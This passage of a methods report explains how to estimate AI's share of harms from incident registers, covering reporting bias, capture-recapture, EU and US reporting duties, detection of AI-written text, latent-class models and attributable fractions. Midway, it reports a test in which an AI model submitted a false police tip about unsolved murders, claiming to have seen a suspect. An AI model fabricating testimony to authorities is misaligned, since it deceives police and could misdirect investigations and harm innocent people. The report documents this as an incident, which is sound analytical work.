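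An analyst therefore shouldn't use monthly counts from this database to measure how often self-driving cars crash. The test is weaker evidence about other harms, since reporters may cover fraud quite differently. It also can't supply a reporting ratio, because neither source includes crashes of ordinary cars. It does suggest that the probability of recording an AI-linked incident changes over time. If it does, the reporting ratio will change too, unless the probability for other incidents changes in proportion.

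### Where unequal recording comes from

Press interest in AI probably pushes the ratio above 1 in registers built from news reports. A reporter may cover a fraud because the caller used a cloned voice and ignore the same fraud committed by a human impostor. Abraham and colleagues estimated that the AI Incident Database had 88% more deepfake incidents when Google searches for "deepfake" were one standard deviation higher, after allowing for the availability of deepfake tools and a time trend. The estimate is uncertain (p = 0.12), and a widely publicised incident can itself cause more searches.

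The effect may fade as a harm becomes familiar, because repeated cases of voice-clone fraud, for example, are less newsworthy than the first. Reporters may also stop covering incidents individually. Paeth and colleagues describe how journalists merge separate incidents into larger stories, such as one about a disinformation campaign, and leave out the details that database editors need to create separate entries. This lowers the number of AI-linked records even if each story gets more attention.

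When victims don't know that AI was involved, the effect on the data depends on the register. If someone complains to a fraud register without realising that the caller's voice was synthetic, the incident is recorded as an ordinary fraud. This is a classification error, and an analyst who has already corrected for it by checking complaints against call recordings shouldn't include it again in the reporting ratio. An AI-only database would miss the same incident altogether. If victims never realise that anything is wrong, the incident is missing from every register. For example, a job applicant rejected by a faulty screening program may assume that someone else was better qualified. Paeth and colleagues add that some harms, such as those from recommendation algorithms, may be spread over thousands of people and be impossible to observe in any one of them.

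Uneven coverage of languages can distort the AI-linked share even if a register captures AI-linked and other incidents at the same rate within each language. Suppose that 1,000 frauds occur in English, 20% of them AI-linked, and 1,000 occur in other languages, 5% of them AI-linked. If a register captures 10% of the English cases and 2% of the rest, it will contain 100 English records, 20 of them AI-linked, and 20 records in other languages, one of them AI-linked. Its AI-linked share is 21/120, or 17.5%, but the true share is 12.5%. Overall, AI-linked frauds are about 1.5 times as likely to be recorded as other frauds, although the two are equally likely to be recorded within each language group. The analyst can remove this bias by estimating the share separately for each language and weighting the results by the true number of incidents in each, if she can estimate that number. The same method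 works for severity, which matters because news reports tend to miss minor incidents.

The number of harms a company discloses depends on how thoroughly it looks for them. If a chatbot provider reviews 5% of conversations one year and 20% the next, it may find four times as many harmful ones even if the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed. A company that checks more carefully can therefore appear more dangerous than one that checks less. Companies also have reasons not to look for harms or report them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that firms may keep fewer records if they fear a court will use them. It also describes how, in American states that exempted breaches of encrypted data from mandatory reporting, companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

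### Ways to estimate the reporting ratio

The most direct method is to take each incident in a mandatory register that covers the harm both with and without AI, and look it up in the voluntary register. Suppose the mandatory register contains 200 AI-linked incidents, of which 60 also appear in the voluntary one, and 1,000 other incidents, of which 100 do. The voluntary register's recording probabilities are then 30% and 10%, a ratio of 3, with a 95% interval from about 2.3 to 4.0. If AI-linked incidents make up 25% of the voluntary register, their true share would be about 8% to 13%.

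Abraham and colleagues compared monthly totals instead of matching individual collisions. Researchers could go further by searching a news archive for each Californian self-driving collision and for a sample of ordinary crashes from police files. Comparing the proportions found in each group would give the reporting ratio for crash news. This ratio would apply only to crashes serious enough to appear in both official sources, and news coverage of smaller ones might differ.

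Where no mandatory register exists, the analyst can audit a random sample of incidents. She needs a source that doesn't depend on complaints, such as a bank's list of suspicious payments, and enough evidence to tell whether each payment was fraudulent and whether AI was involved. Suppose an audit of 500 frauds finds that 50 are AI-linked. If the register includes 15 of those 50 and 45 of the other 450, the recording rates are 30% and 10%, and the ratio is again 3. But its interval runs from about 1.8 to 5.0, so correcting a recorded share of 25% gives 6% to 16%. The audit's own AI-linked share of 10% has a narrower interval, about 8% to 13%. She should therefore use the audit's share for the audited population and keep the ratio for similar places or periods that she can't audit.

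Victim surveys can reach people who told nobody, by asking a random sample of the public whether they suffered the harm, whether AI was involved and whether they reported it. Most harms are rare, so even a large survey may find few AI-linked incidents. If 1% of people are victims each year and a tenth of those incidents are AI-linked, a survey of 10,000 people will find about 100 victims, ten of them in AI-linked incidents. If three of those ten and nine of the other 90 had reported the harm, the estimated reporting rate would be three times as high for AI-linked incidents as for others, with an interval from about 1 to 9 for that ratio. Victims may also forget incidents they never reported, and they may be as unaware of AI's involvement when answering a survey as when making a complaint.

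### Capture-recapture

*Capture-recapture* estimates the number of missing incidents from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what proportion of a second catch has marks. If the first list contains n₁ incidents, the second contains n₂, and m appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The second list should include the same proportion of the first list's incidents (m/n₁) as of all incidents (n₂/N). Setting these equal and solving for N gives N = n₁n₂/m.

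To find the reporting ratio, the analyst applies the formula separately to AI-linked and other incidents. In this invented example, the lists are police reports and refund claims to banks:

| | Police reports | Refund claims | On both | Estimated total | Share reported to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-linked | 60 | 50 | 15 | 200 | 30% |
| Other | 80 | 90 | 9 | 800 | 10% |

The police file has a reporting ratio of 3. Its recorded share is 60/140, or 43%, and the estimated true share is 200/1,000, or 20%.

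The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an incident's chance of being on the other, that every incident has the same chance of being on at least one list, and that the analyst can recognise the same incident on both. If banks required a police report before giving a refund, the overlap would be too large and the estimated total too small. If the analyst overlooked five of the 15 AI-linked matches, her estimate of the AI-linked total would rise from 200 to 300.

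Two lists that draw on the same news break the independence assumption in the worst way. Suppose that 10,000 incidents occur, 1,000 of them AI-linked, and that the press covers 30% of the AI-linked incidents and 10% of the others. Two databases each pick up a random half of the covered incidents:

| | True total | In the news | Database 1 | Database 2 | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
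| AI-linked | 1,000 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 75 | 300 |
| Other | 9,000 | 900 | 450 | 450 | 225 | 900 |

The formula correctly estimates how many incidents were in the news, but it leaves out the 8,800 that were not. The estimated AI-linked share is 300/1,200, or 25%, when the true share is 10%. Each database contains half of the AI-linked incidents in the news and half of the others, so the estimated reporting ratio is 1 and the analyst would wrongly conclude that no correction was necessary. Adding more news-based databases would not help, because an incident that no journalist covers can't appear in any of them.

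The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend heavily on news reports, so their overlap can't show how many incidents the news missed. The MIT tracker is even less suitable as a second list because it takes its entries from the AI Incident Database. Every MIT entry would match one in that database, so the capture-recapture formula would return the database's own size as the estimated total. Police files, insurance claims and hospital records are better candidates, because incidents reach them by different routes.

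### Reporting duties in December 2026

Mandatory reporting could provide a more complete list, but the main duties for AI are new or not yet in force:

| Duty | In force in December 2026? | Are the reports public? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI systems | Not in practice | No reports yet |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes, since August 2025 | No |
| California, frontier models | Yes, since January 2026 | No, but anonymised annual summaries are due from January 2027 |
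| California, autonomous vehicle testing | Yes | Yes |
| New York, frontier models | No, from 1 January 2027 | No reports yet |

The broadest of these is Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within ten days if someone has died. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* still gives a start date of 2 August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment, reproduced in the institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives later start dates for the reporting duty in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*: 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

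Even then, coverage will be incomplete. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), listed systems already on the market before December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk rules unless someone substantially modifies them after that date, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Voice cloning is not a listed use, so most voice-clone fraud would probably fall outside Article 73. The EU reporting duty already in force covers only developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

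The two state laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, are narrower still. They target catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause mass casualties, and would not normally cover an individual fraud. California gives developers 15 days to report and New York will give them 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, New York's reporting form must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. An analyst could not tell from these items how many people used the model without harm. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents.

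None of these duties would supply a reporting ratio on its own, because they cover only incidents involving AI. Matching their reports to a news archive could show what proportion of serious AI-linked incidents reach the press, but the analyst would need access to the individual reports, which are confidential in most cases. She would also need the same proportion for comparable incidents without AI, which would have to come from police, hospital or consumer-protection records.

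Mandatory reporting can also filter incidents by cause. Under the 15-day rule in Article 73, a provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The reports may therefore already leave out incidents in which a system was present but apparently made no difference. Multiplying by 1 − 1/RR could then correct for those incidents twice, as it could with CSET's definition of AI harm.

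Severity thresholds also keep minor incidents out of the record. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm. Voluntary schemes can collect minor incidents, but participation varies widely. The American aviation scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975, while only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined a similar scheme for rail.

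Insurance claims could supply more of the missing data than reports of AI incidents alone. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers build a shared AI incident database combining public records with private data from policyholders. The database would be more useful for estimating a population attributable fraction if insurers also included ordinary claims for the same kinds of loss and asked about AI use on every claim form. Insurers already know how many policyholders made no claim, though not how many of those used AI. Uninsured losses would still be missing.

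## Estimating AI use when incident records do not show it

On 18 July 2026, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to recall seeing a person "matching the description" in the area. Its developer, Anthropic, had told it to make up and perform tasks on random web pages. The tip went to spam. Police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September.

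An analyst could not have worked out the AI-linked share of false tips from the police file. *Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions that the web page gave no description of the killer, which made the text of the tip odd, but a human liar could have made the same slip. The analyst could have identified who wrote the tip only from the developer's logs, and one developer's logs don't cover tips written with other companies' models.

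Without logs of AI use, an analyst has to infer it from indirect evidence. Some methods estimate only how common AI use is, while others directly estimate how many incidents AI caused.

### The AI-written share of a body of text

Language models use some words more often than people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "furthermore" appears in 1% of sentences written by people and 5% of sentences written by a model. If it appears in 1.8% of the sentences in a file, the AI-written share is (1.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 20%. This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, with the word used as a very poor classifier (5% sensitivity, 1% false-positive rate).

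The word can't reliably show whether a single sentence is AI-written, because only 56% of the sentences that contain it would be. It can still give a good estimate of the AI-written share of a large file. With 100,000 sentences, the 95% interval would be about ± 2 percentage points, but with 1,000 it would be ± 21 points.

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) combines many words in this way. The researchers wanted to know how much of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences came from language models, and they avoided classifying individual reviews because AI detectors are unreliable. Their method has four steps:

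1. Give a language model the instructions that the human writers received, and have it produce a set of AI-written texts.
2. Measure how often each word appears in the AI-written texts and in texts known to be human.
3. Test the method on mixtures with a known AI-written share.
4. Find the share α that makes the words in the real file most probable.

For the last step, let P(x) be the probability of the words in a text x if a person wrote it, and Q(x) the probability if a model did. The estimate is the α that maximises the sum, over all texts, of

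log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the estimated AI-written share was 1.5%, all of it false positives. The estimate reached 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later.

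They also tested the method on mixtures of AI-written complaints and human ones from before ChatGPT:

| True AI-written share | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 12.2% |
| 15% | 17.1% |
| 17.5% | 19.4% |
| 25% | 26.5% |

Every estimate in the table was about two percentage points too high, so an estimate of 17.7% corresponds to a true share of about 16%. Liang and colleagues suggest treating their results as a lower bound, because the method misses AI text that people have heavily edited and text from models that imitate human writing well. But the results are a lower bound only if the missed text amounts to more than about two points, which is plausible but can't be shown by these tests.

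The method assumes that people still write as they did before 2022. If they have picked up words from chatbots, the sentences they write themselves will raise the estimate. Differences between groups of writers could also be mistaken for differences in AI use. The estimates for 2024 range from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas, a range that seems too wide for AI use alone to explain. The flat line after August 2023 does not prove that adoption stopped, since newer models may be harder to detect.

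The 17.7% reflects complainants' use of AI to write their complaints, not whether AI contributed to the problems they reported. Because it is a share of sentences, it could mean that AI wrote about 18% of complaints in full, or a third of the sentences in 53% of complaints.

### AI-written spam and phishing

The method is more useful when the text itself causes the harm, as in *phishing*, where an email tricks the reader into giving away money or passwords. AI detectors calibrated on emails from before ChatGPT suggest that, in one security company's collection of malicious emails, AI had written at least 51% of the spam by April 2025 but only about 14% of the business email compromise attacks. In these attacks, the sender usually poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. An estimate for spam is therefore a poor guide to more targeted fraud.

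Figures from companies that sell phishing protection disagree even more. *SoK* (2025), a review of AI-written phishing, cites a KnowBe4 report that 82% of phishing emails involve language models. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) reports that Hoxhunt put the AI-generated share below 5% for most of 2025, before a 14-fold increase late in the year. The companies see different emails and may count different things as AI involvement, so averaging the two figures would make no sense.

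Even an accurate share gives only a ceiling for the PAF. The analyst can estimate the PAF itself by comparing the AI-written share of successful emails with the AI-written share of all emails. Suppose AI wrote 30% of the emails that led to a payment and 15% of all emails delivered. The case-control formula then gives a PAF of (30 − 15)/(100 − 15), or about 18%, and no one has to judge individual emails.

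That 18% assumes that, without AI, offenders would have sent the same number of emails and written them all themselves. If they would not have replaced the AI-written emails, removing AI would have prevented all 30%. The word frequencies can't show where the answer lies between 18% and 30%, because it depends on how much offenders would have been willing to write by hand.

### Combining several weak signals

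Doctors can rarely take a sample from a child's lung to find out what caused pneumonia, so they test blood or swabs from the nose and throat instead. Blood cultures miss most infections, while swabs often find bacteria living harmlessly in the throat.

The Pneumonia Etiology Research for Child Health study (PERCH) faced this problem with more than 4,000 sick children and 5,000 others in seven countries. *Bayesian Estimation of Pneumonia Etiology* (Deloria Knoll, Fu and colleagues, 2017) explains the study's solution with a hypothetical example. Of 600 children with pneumonia, nine (1.5%) have a blood culture positive for the bacterium pneumococcus. If blood cultures detect 5% to 20% of such infections, pneumococcus causes 7.5% to 30% of the cases.

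Swabs find large amounts of the bacterium in 30% of the sick children, with an odds ratio of 2 compared with healthy children. The usual attributable fraction is 30% × (1 − 1/2), or 15%, but this assumes that swabs detect every infection. To correct for missed infections, Deloria Knoll and colleagues divide the 15% by a sensitivity of 50% to 90% and get a share of 17% to 30%.

Dividing by the sensitivity is a shortcut. The bias is the same as when a classifier misses exposed people. With Se for the sensitivity and ψ for the share of healthy children who test positive,

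ordinary attributable fraction = true share × (Se − ψ) / (1 − ψ)

Correcting with the exact formula widens the swab-based range to 17–38%, but its overlap with the blood-culture range stays the same.

Deloria Knoll and colleagues tested the ordinary method on 500 simulated data sets, each with 600 cases and 600 controls. Four pathogens, A to D, caused 90% of the cases. The last column applies the formula above to each pathogen separately:

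| Pathogen | True share of cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Expected attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100% | 85% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 15% | 75% | 85% | 10.6% |
| D | 15% | 75% | 50% | 7.5% |

The simulations confirmed that the ordinary method underestimates a cause's share of cases when sensitivity is below 100%, and that low specificity makes this worse. The method often assigned the missed cases to the category for pathogens not tested for. In a similar study of AI-linked fraud, it would wrongly assign missed AI cases to "no AI".

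PERCH's own model is a latent-class model that also uses data from controls. Controls don't have pneumonia, so any positive swab from them is a false positive for the cause of pneumonia. Their results therefore give a direct estimate of the swabs' specificity, and only sensitivity needs an informative prior. For each child, the model calculates how likely the test results are under each possible cause. The posterior gives the probability of each cause for that child and each cause's share of all cases. In the simulations, the model was less biased than the ordinary method for all four pathogens.

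For voice-clone fraud, a match in a provider's logs or a cloning program on a seized computer would be like a blood culture, nearly conclusive but rarely available. A detector's result on a saved voicemail, or the victim's impression of the voice, would be more like a swab, which is easier to get but less conclusive. The model can combine both kinds of evidence even when most incidents have only one.

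The priors for the conclusive evidence need the most care. In another simulation, blood cultures detected only 5% of infections, but the prior put their sensitivity between 10% and 20%. The estimates for the pathogens that depended most on blood cultures were about 4%, when the true figure was 10%. When the true sensitivity was 15%, widening the prior from 5%–25% to 1%–50% changed no estimate by more than one percentage point, though it widened some intervals by five or six points. An analyst who doesn't know how often police recover a cloned recording should therefore choose a wide prior.

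The model also assumes that an infection makes a positive result more likely only on tests for that infection. PERCH allowed for some shared errors, such as a badly taken sample that makes every test negative. A fraud model would similarly need to allow for victims who remember little of the call.

### Why finding AI is not enough

In areas where malaria is common, many healthy people carry the parasite. Bisoffi, Sirima and colleagues (2010), in *Accuracy of a rapid diagnostic test on the diagnosis of malaria infection*, examined patients at ten clinics in Burkina Faso at the end of the dry season and again at the end of the rainy season:

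| | Dry season | Rainy season |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever who carried the parasite | 22% | 64% |
| Patients without fever who carried it | 15% | 37% |
| Carriers' fevers attributable to malaria | 11% | 69% |
| All fevers attributable to malaria (PAF) | 2% | 44% |

In the dry season, more than a fifth of patients with fever had malaria parasites, but malaria caused only about one in fifty of the fevers. A doctor could therefore mistake the cause of a fever even when a rapid test correctly detected the parasite. Among dry-season patients with fever and a positive test, malaria caused the fever in only 9%.

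Confounding can matter a lot when the effect is small. A crude calculation from the dry-season counts, leaving out patients with a recent fever, gives a PAF of about 7%, three times the published figure. Patients with fever were on average 11 years younger than the others, and the researchers adjusted for age and the number of parasites in the blood. In the rainy season, the crude calculation gives 45%, close to the published 44%.

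How often malaria causes an infected person's fever also varies between places. *Quantifying the contribution of Plasmodium falciparum malaria to febrile illness* estimates that malaria caused 28% of fevers among infected African children under five in 2014, ranging from 15% in Niger to 87% in Swaziland.

Chatbot use may soon be common among fraud victims mainly because it is common among everyone, much as malaria infection in the dry season is common among people with a fever. Heavy infections are more likely to cause a fever than light ones. Similarly, a chatbot is more likely to have contributed to a fraud if the victim asked it about the investment than if they used it for recipes, so it helps to record how each victim used the chatbot and to separate these two groups.

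*Latent class models for diagnostic test accuracy with application to fever aetiology* (Keddie, 2024) extends the PERCH approach to fever in Laos, Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe. Among children admitted to hospital in Malawi, 50% tested positive for malaria, but the model attributed 74% of the children's fevers to malaria, with a 95% credible interval of 55% to 92%. Subtracting background infections can only lower the estimate, so the increase must come from allowing for infections the tests missed. Keddie based the prior for the rapid test's sensitivity, 65% to 89%, on a review of earlier studies, and warned that the model is only weakly identifiable.

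PERCH and Keddie both needed controls without the illness. Records from before the tool existed can show how often a signal falsely indicates AI use. They can't replace such controls, though, because they don't show how many unharmed people use AI today.

### Using a side effect as a marker

When an exposure is very common, as smoking once was and chatbot use is becoming, even a small error in the estimated exposure among controls can noticeably change the PAF. In Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's early case-control study, 97% of the lung cancer patients had smoked, but so had 92% of the controls. Keddie calculates a PAF of 64% from their data. If the true figure for the controls had been 90%, the PAF would have been 70%.

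For many countries, researchers had no reliable history of who had smoked, how much and for how long. In 1992, Richard Peto, Alan Lopez and colleagues solved this by using lung cancer itself as a marker of smoking. People who have never smoked rarely die of it, long-term smokers often do, and many countries record the deaths. The method compares a country's lung cancer death rate with the rates among smokers and people who had never smoked in a large American study:

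smoking impact ratio = (national rate − never-smokers' rate) / (smokers' rate − never-smokers' rate)

Suppose the lung cancer rate per 100,000 people is 100 nationally, 10 among never-smokers and 190 among smokers (invented figures). The ratio is (100 − 10)/(190 − 10), or 50%, so the country has as much lung cancer as if half its people had smoked like the Americans in the study. This is again the Rogan-Gladen formula, with lung cancer as the test for smoking.

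The analyst then uses the 50% as the exposed share in Levin's formula to estimate smoking's part in other diseases. If smoking doubles the risk of heart disease, the formula gives a PAF of 33%. Peto and Lopez halved the excess risk for other diseases as a precaution against confounding. In this example, that would reduce the relative risk from 2 to 1.5 and the PAF to 20%.

A marker of AI use would have to be rare without AI, occur at a known rate when people use AI, and appear in records that someone already keeps. Citations of non-existent court cases are a possible example, since chatbots sometimes invent cases and lawyers have cited them in court. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 filings cite a non-existent case, compared with 0.1 in 1,000 before chatbots, and that the rate among AI-drafted filings is 20 in 1,000. AI would then have drafted about 10% of the filings (1.9/19.9). If newer models have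 cut the rate among AI-drafted filings to 5 in 1,000, the estimate from the same data rises to 39%.

An AI marker is hard to find mainly because AI systems and offenders' behavior can change quickly. Cigarettes changed slowly enough for the American study to measure their effects over years. A language model's error rate can change with each release, and an offender who knows about a marker can remove it. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns that some providers add to generated images or audio, are more promising because the provider can measure how often a detector finds them, but offenders can choose a tool that adds none. For voice-clone fraud, no existing side effect of AI use seems to meet all the requirements for a marker.

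### Counting excess incidents

An analyst can also avoid measuring exposure altogether. She predicts how many incidents would have occurred without the AI tool from the period before its launch, and compares this with the number that did. The PAF is then

(observed incidents − expected incidents) / observed incidents

The prediction is the difficult part. In an invented example, monthly complaints about callers posing as relatives rose steadily from 770 to 1,000 over two years. A voice-cloning tool then came out, and complaints averaged 1,250 a month over the next year.

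| What would have happened without the tool | Expected complaints a month | PAF |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints return to their average for the previous two years | 885 | 29% |
| The rise continues at the same pace | 1,065 | 15% |
| The rise continues, and a new instant-payment service adds 100 a month | 1,165 | 7% |

Allowing for the earlier trend halves the estimate. The payment service is harder to adjust for because it started at the same time as the tool, so the series doesn't show how many of the extra complaints each caused. If the analyst thinks other changes added from 0 to 200 complaints a month, the PAF could be anywhere from −1% to 15%, and collecting more months of data will not narrow that range.

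A Bayesian time-series model would simulate many continuations of the old series and compute the PAF from each to produce a credible interval. But unless the model includes a prior for simultaneous changes, the interval will cover only the series' ordinary variation and may look very precise.

Text-message fraud can serve as a comparison series because it needs no voice, but the payment service would affect it too. If it ran 9% above its own trend in the same year, the analyst could raise the expected number of voice complaints by 9%, to about 1,161, which gives a PAF of 7%. But if the tool led offenders to switch from texts to calls, it would have reduced text-message fraud, making the expected number too low and the PAF too high.

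Published claims about AI and phishing often skip these steps. The security company Cofense reported that its filters caught a phishing email every 19 seconds in 2025, compared with every 42 seconds in 2024, and said AI was helping attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Infosecurity Magazine gave that explanation in its headline, *AI Drives Doubling of Phishing Attacks in a Year*. If AI caused the whole increase, its PAF for 2025 would be 1 − 19/42, or 55%. But better filters or more customers would also raise the number of emails caught.

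A PAF can't exceed the AI-linked share, which gives a simple check on such claims. If Hoxhunt's figure of less than 5% for most of 2025 applied to the emails that Cofense caught, AI-written text could not explain a PAF of 55%, but KnowBe4's figure of 82% would allow it. AI might also help offenders in ways that leave no trace in the wording, such as finding targets.

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam messages that people had posted on Reddit, found that scams that try to get the recipient to reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became widely available. The researchers think language models plausibly contributed but say they can't measure how much.

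The timing of a rise in harm can also give some evidence of whether AI contributed to it. In Liang and colleagues' data, AI-written complaints began rising sharply three to four months after ChatGPT's release and levelled off within a year. A harm that rises in the month a tool launches, before many people have tried it, may have another cause, although offenders may adopt a tool faster than consumers do.

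Withdrawals and outages avoid some of these difficulties. If a provider withdraws a voice-cloning product, the resulting fall in fraud already accounts for offenders who switch to rival products. Outages are so short that slow trends hardly affect the estimate. If a product fails for six hours and 30 frauds occur instead of the expected 40, the estimated PAF is 25%, with a 95% interval of about −7% to 49%. Twenty such outages with the same proportions would narrow the interval to about 19% to 31%.

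Offenders can also wait for an outage to end. If eight of every ten missing frauds took place the next day, the outage prevented only 5% of frauds. The analyst should therefore count frauds on the following days too, even though this widens the interval. An outage can't show what offenders would do if they lost the tool for good.

### Weak proxies for exposure

When no one knows how many people use a tool, researchers sometimes substitute a number that might rise and fall with use. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues counted the stars, a kind of bookmark, on eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their index halves the weight of each star every 24 months, so 10,000 stars from two years ago count as 5,000.

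The model assumes that, other things being equal, expected incidents are proportional to this index. But people can star a project without using it or use it without starring it. The index also leaves out commercial apps, which many people use to make deepfakes, and can't show which country the users are in. Abraham and colleagues accept that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use.

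After adjusting for the index and for media attention, Abraham and colleagues found a lasting rise in deepfake incidents from March 2022. The rise appeared whether the weight of a GitHub star halved every 6, 12 or 24 months, but varying the half-life doesn't test whether stars track use. They link the rise to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But both programs first appeared on GitHub in 2023, so their release can't explain a change that began in March 2022.

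A poor proxy can also create an apparent effect. Abraham and colleagues report a large fall in adjusted risk after TikTok's August 2020 policy, but the database contained hardly any deepfake incidents before 2023. If the index was rising while the number of incidents stayed near zero, the adjusted risk would have fallen even without the policy.

Exposure data are much better for self-driving cars, because companies testing them in California must report the miles they drive. These reports make it possible to calculate incidents per million miles, which fell from December 2020 to November 2024 while the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database stayed roughly flat. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

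Even a proxy that tracks use perfectly gives only relative changes, while Levin's formula needs the actual share of people exposed. Suppose that an index doubles and the tool's relative risk is 4:

| Share of people using the tool at the start (invented) | PAF at the start | PAF after the index doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 10% | 23% | 38% |

A survey of use at one date would show which row applies. The analyst could then use the index to update the exposed share between surveys, with a prior that lets the number of users per star drift.

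## A complete calculation, from flagged records to an attributable fraction

Even an analyst who knows exactly which incidents involved AI has to work out how many would have happened anyway. That requires a relative risk, which incident records do not contain. Without one, she can still put an upper bound on the population attributable fraction (PAF).

### The AI-linked share as an upper limit

Miettinen's formula multiplies the AI-linked share of incidents by 1 − 1/RR. That factor cannot exceed one, so the PAF cannot exceed the AI-linked share. This limit holds even if the relative risk is confounded or unknown, because removing AI cannot prevent an incident in which AI played no part.

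How close the PAF comes to the limit depends on the relative risk. For an AI-linked share of 9.3%:

| Relative risk | Attributable fraction among the exposed | PAF |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 80% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 95% | 8.9% |

The PAF is close to the limit when the harm hardly ever happens without AI. If a bank let customers move money by speaking a passphrase, and only a cloned voice could fool the system, nearly every AI-linked theft through it would be attributable to cloning. Scammers successfully posed as grandsons on the phone before voice cloning existed, so the PAF for that scam is probably well below the limit.

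Even a strong effect gives a small PAF if few of the cases were exposed. Webster's *Relative risks, the probability of necessity, and attributable fractions* simulates a population in which the exposure triples the risk. The PAF is 17%, because only about a quarter of the cases were exposed.

The limit applies to the share of all incidents rather than the share of records, and only if the analyst has counted every AI-linked incident. The 6% of investment fraud complaints to the FBI that mention AI is therefore not an upper limit, because many victims can't tell whether the offender used AI. The limit can also fail if AI causes incidents indirectly. For example, a gang might use money from voice-cloning calls to hire people to make ordinary calls. Removing voice cloning would then prevent some losses that involved no AI.

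### Relative risks from randomised trials

In a randomised trial, exposure is assigned at random, so confounding is not a problem. Researchers could phone volunteers who had agreed to a test at an unannounced time, using a clone of a relative's voice for a random half of them and an actor's voice for the rest. If, to use invented figures, 12% of the first group and 6% of the second agreed to send money, the relative risk would be 2.

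The trial's 50% is based on the risk per call, but cloning may also change the number of calls. If cloning lets a gang make twice as many calls, then without it the gang would make half as many, each half as likely to succeed. A quarter of the losses would remain, so the attributable fraction among the exposed would be 75% instead of 50%.

Chatbot trials have so far measured milder outcomes than those in incident databases. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal workings to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, to varying degrees. The relationship-seeking versions raised users' sadness at the end of conversations by six points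 on a 100-point scale. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

These results can't supply a relative risk for suicide. All the participants used AI, so the main comparison is between designs, not between using AI and not using it. Suicide is also far too rare. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. That is roughly 15 per 100,000 people, so a four-week trial of this size would include about 0.02 suicides on average. A trial with a good chance of detecting a doubled risk would need to follow about 300,000 people for a year, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve it.

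*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) does have a comparison without AI, since participants either chatted with the companion chatbot Replika or played word games for three weeks. The trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on social health or loneliness, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). With so few people, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. Scale scores are also hard to convert into a relative risk. For example, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) scores emotional dependence from 1 to 5, and an analyst would need to know how much each extra point raises the risk of the harm she is counting.

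### Cohorts and reverse causation

In a cohort study of users and non-users, a provider's logs would record use much more accurately than people remember it, but they cover only that provider's users. To estimate a relative risk, the analyst would have to link the logs to hospital, police or bank records and find comparable non-users.

Dropout can also bias a study's results. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, but reached only 439 of them again about a year later. If the people who fared worst were the least likely to reply, the study would understate the harm.

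Zhang and colleagues found that people who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey had lower well-being. Use at the first survey had no significant direct association with later well-being after the researchers adjusted for earlier well-being and later use. Because they measured later use and later well-being at the same time, the association between them doesn't show which came first.

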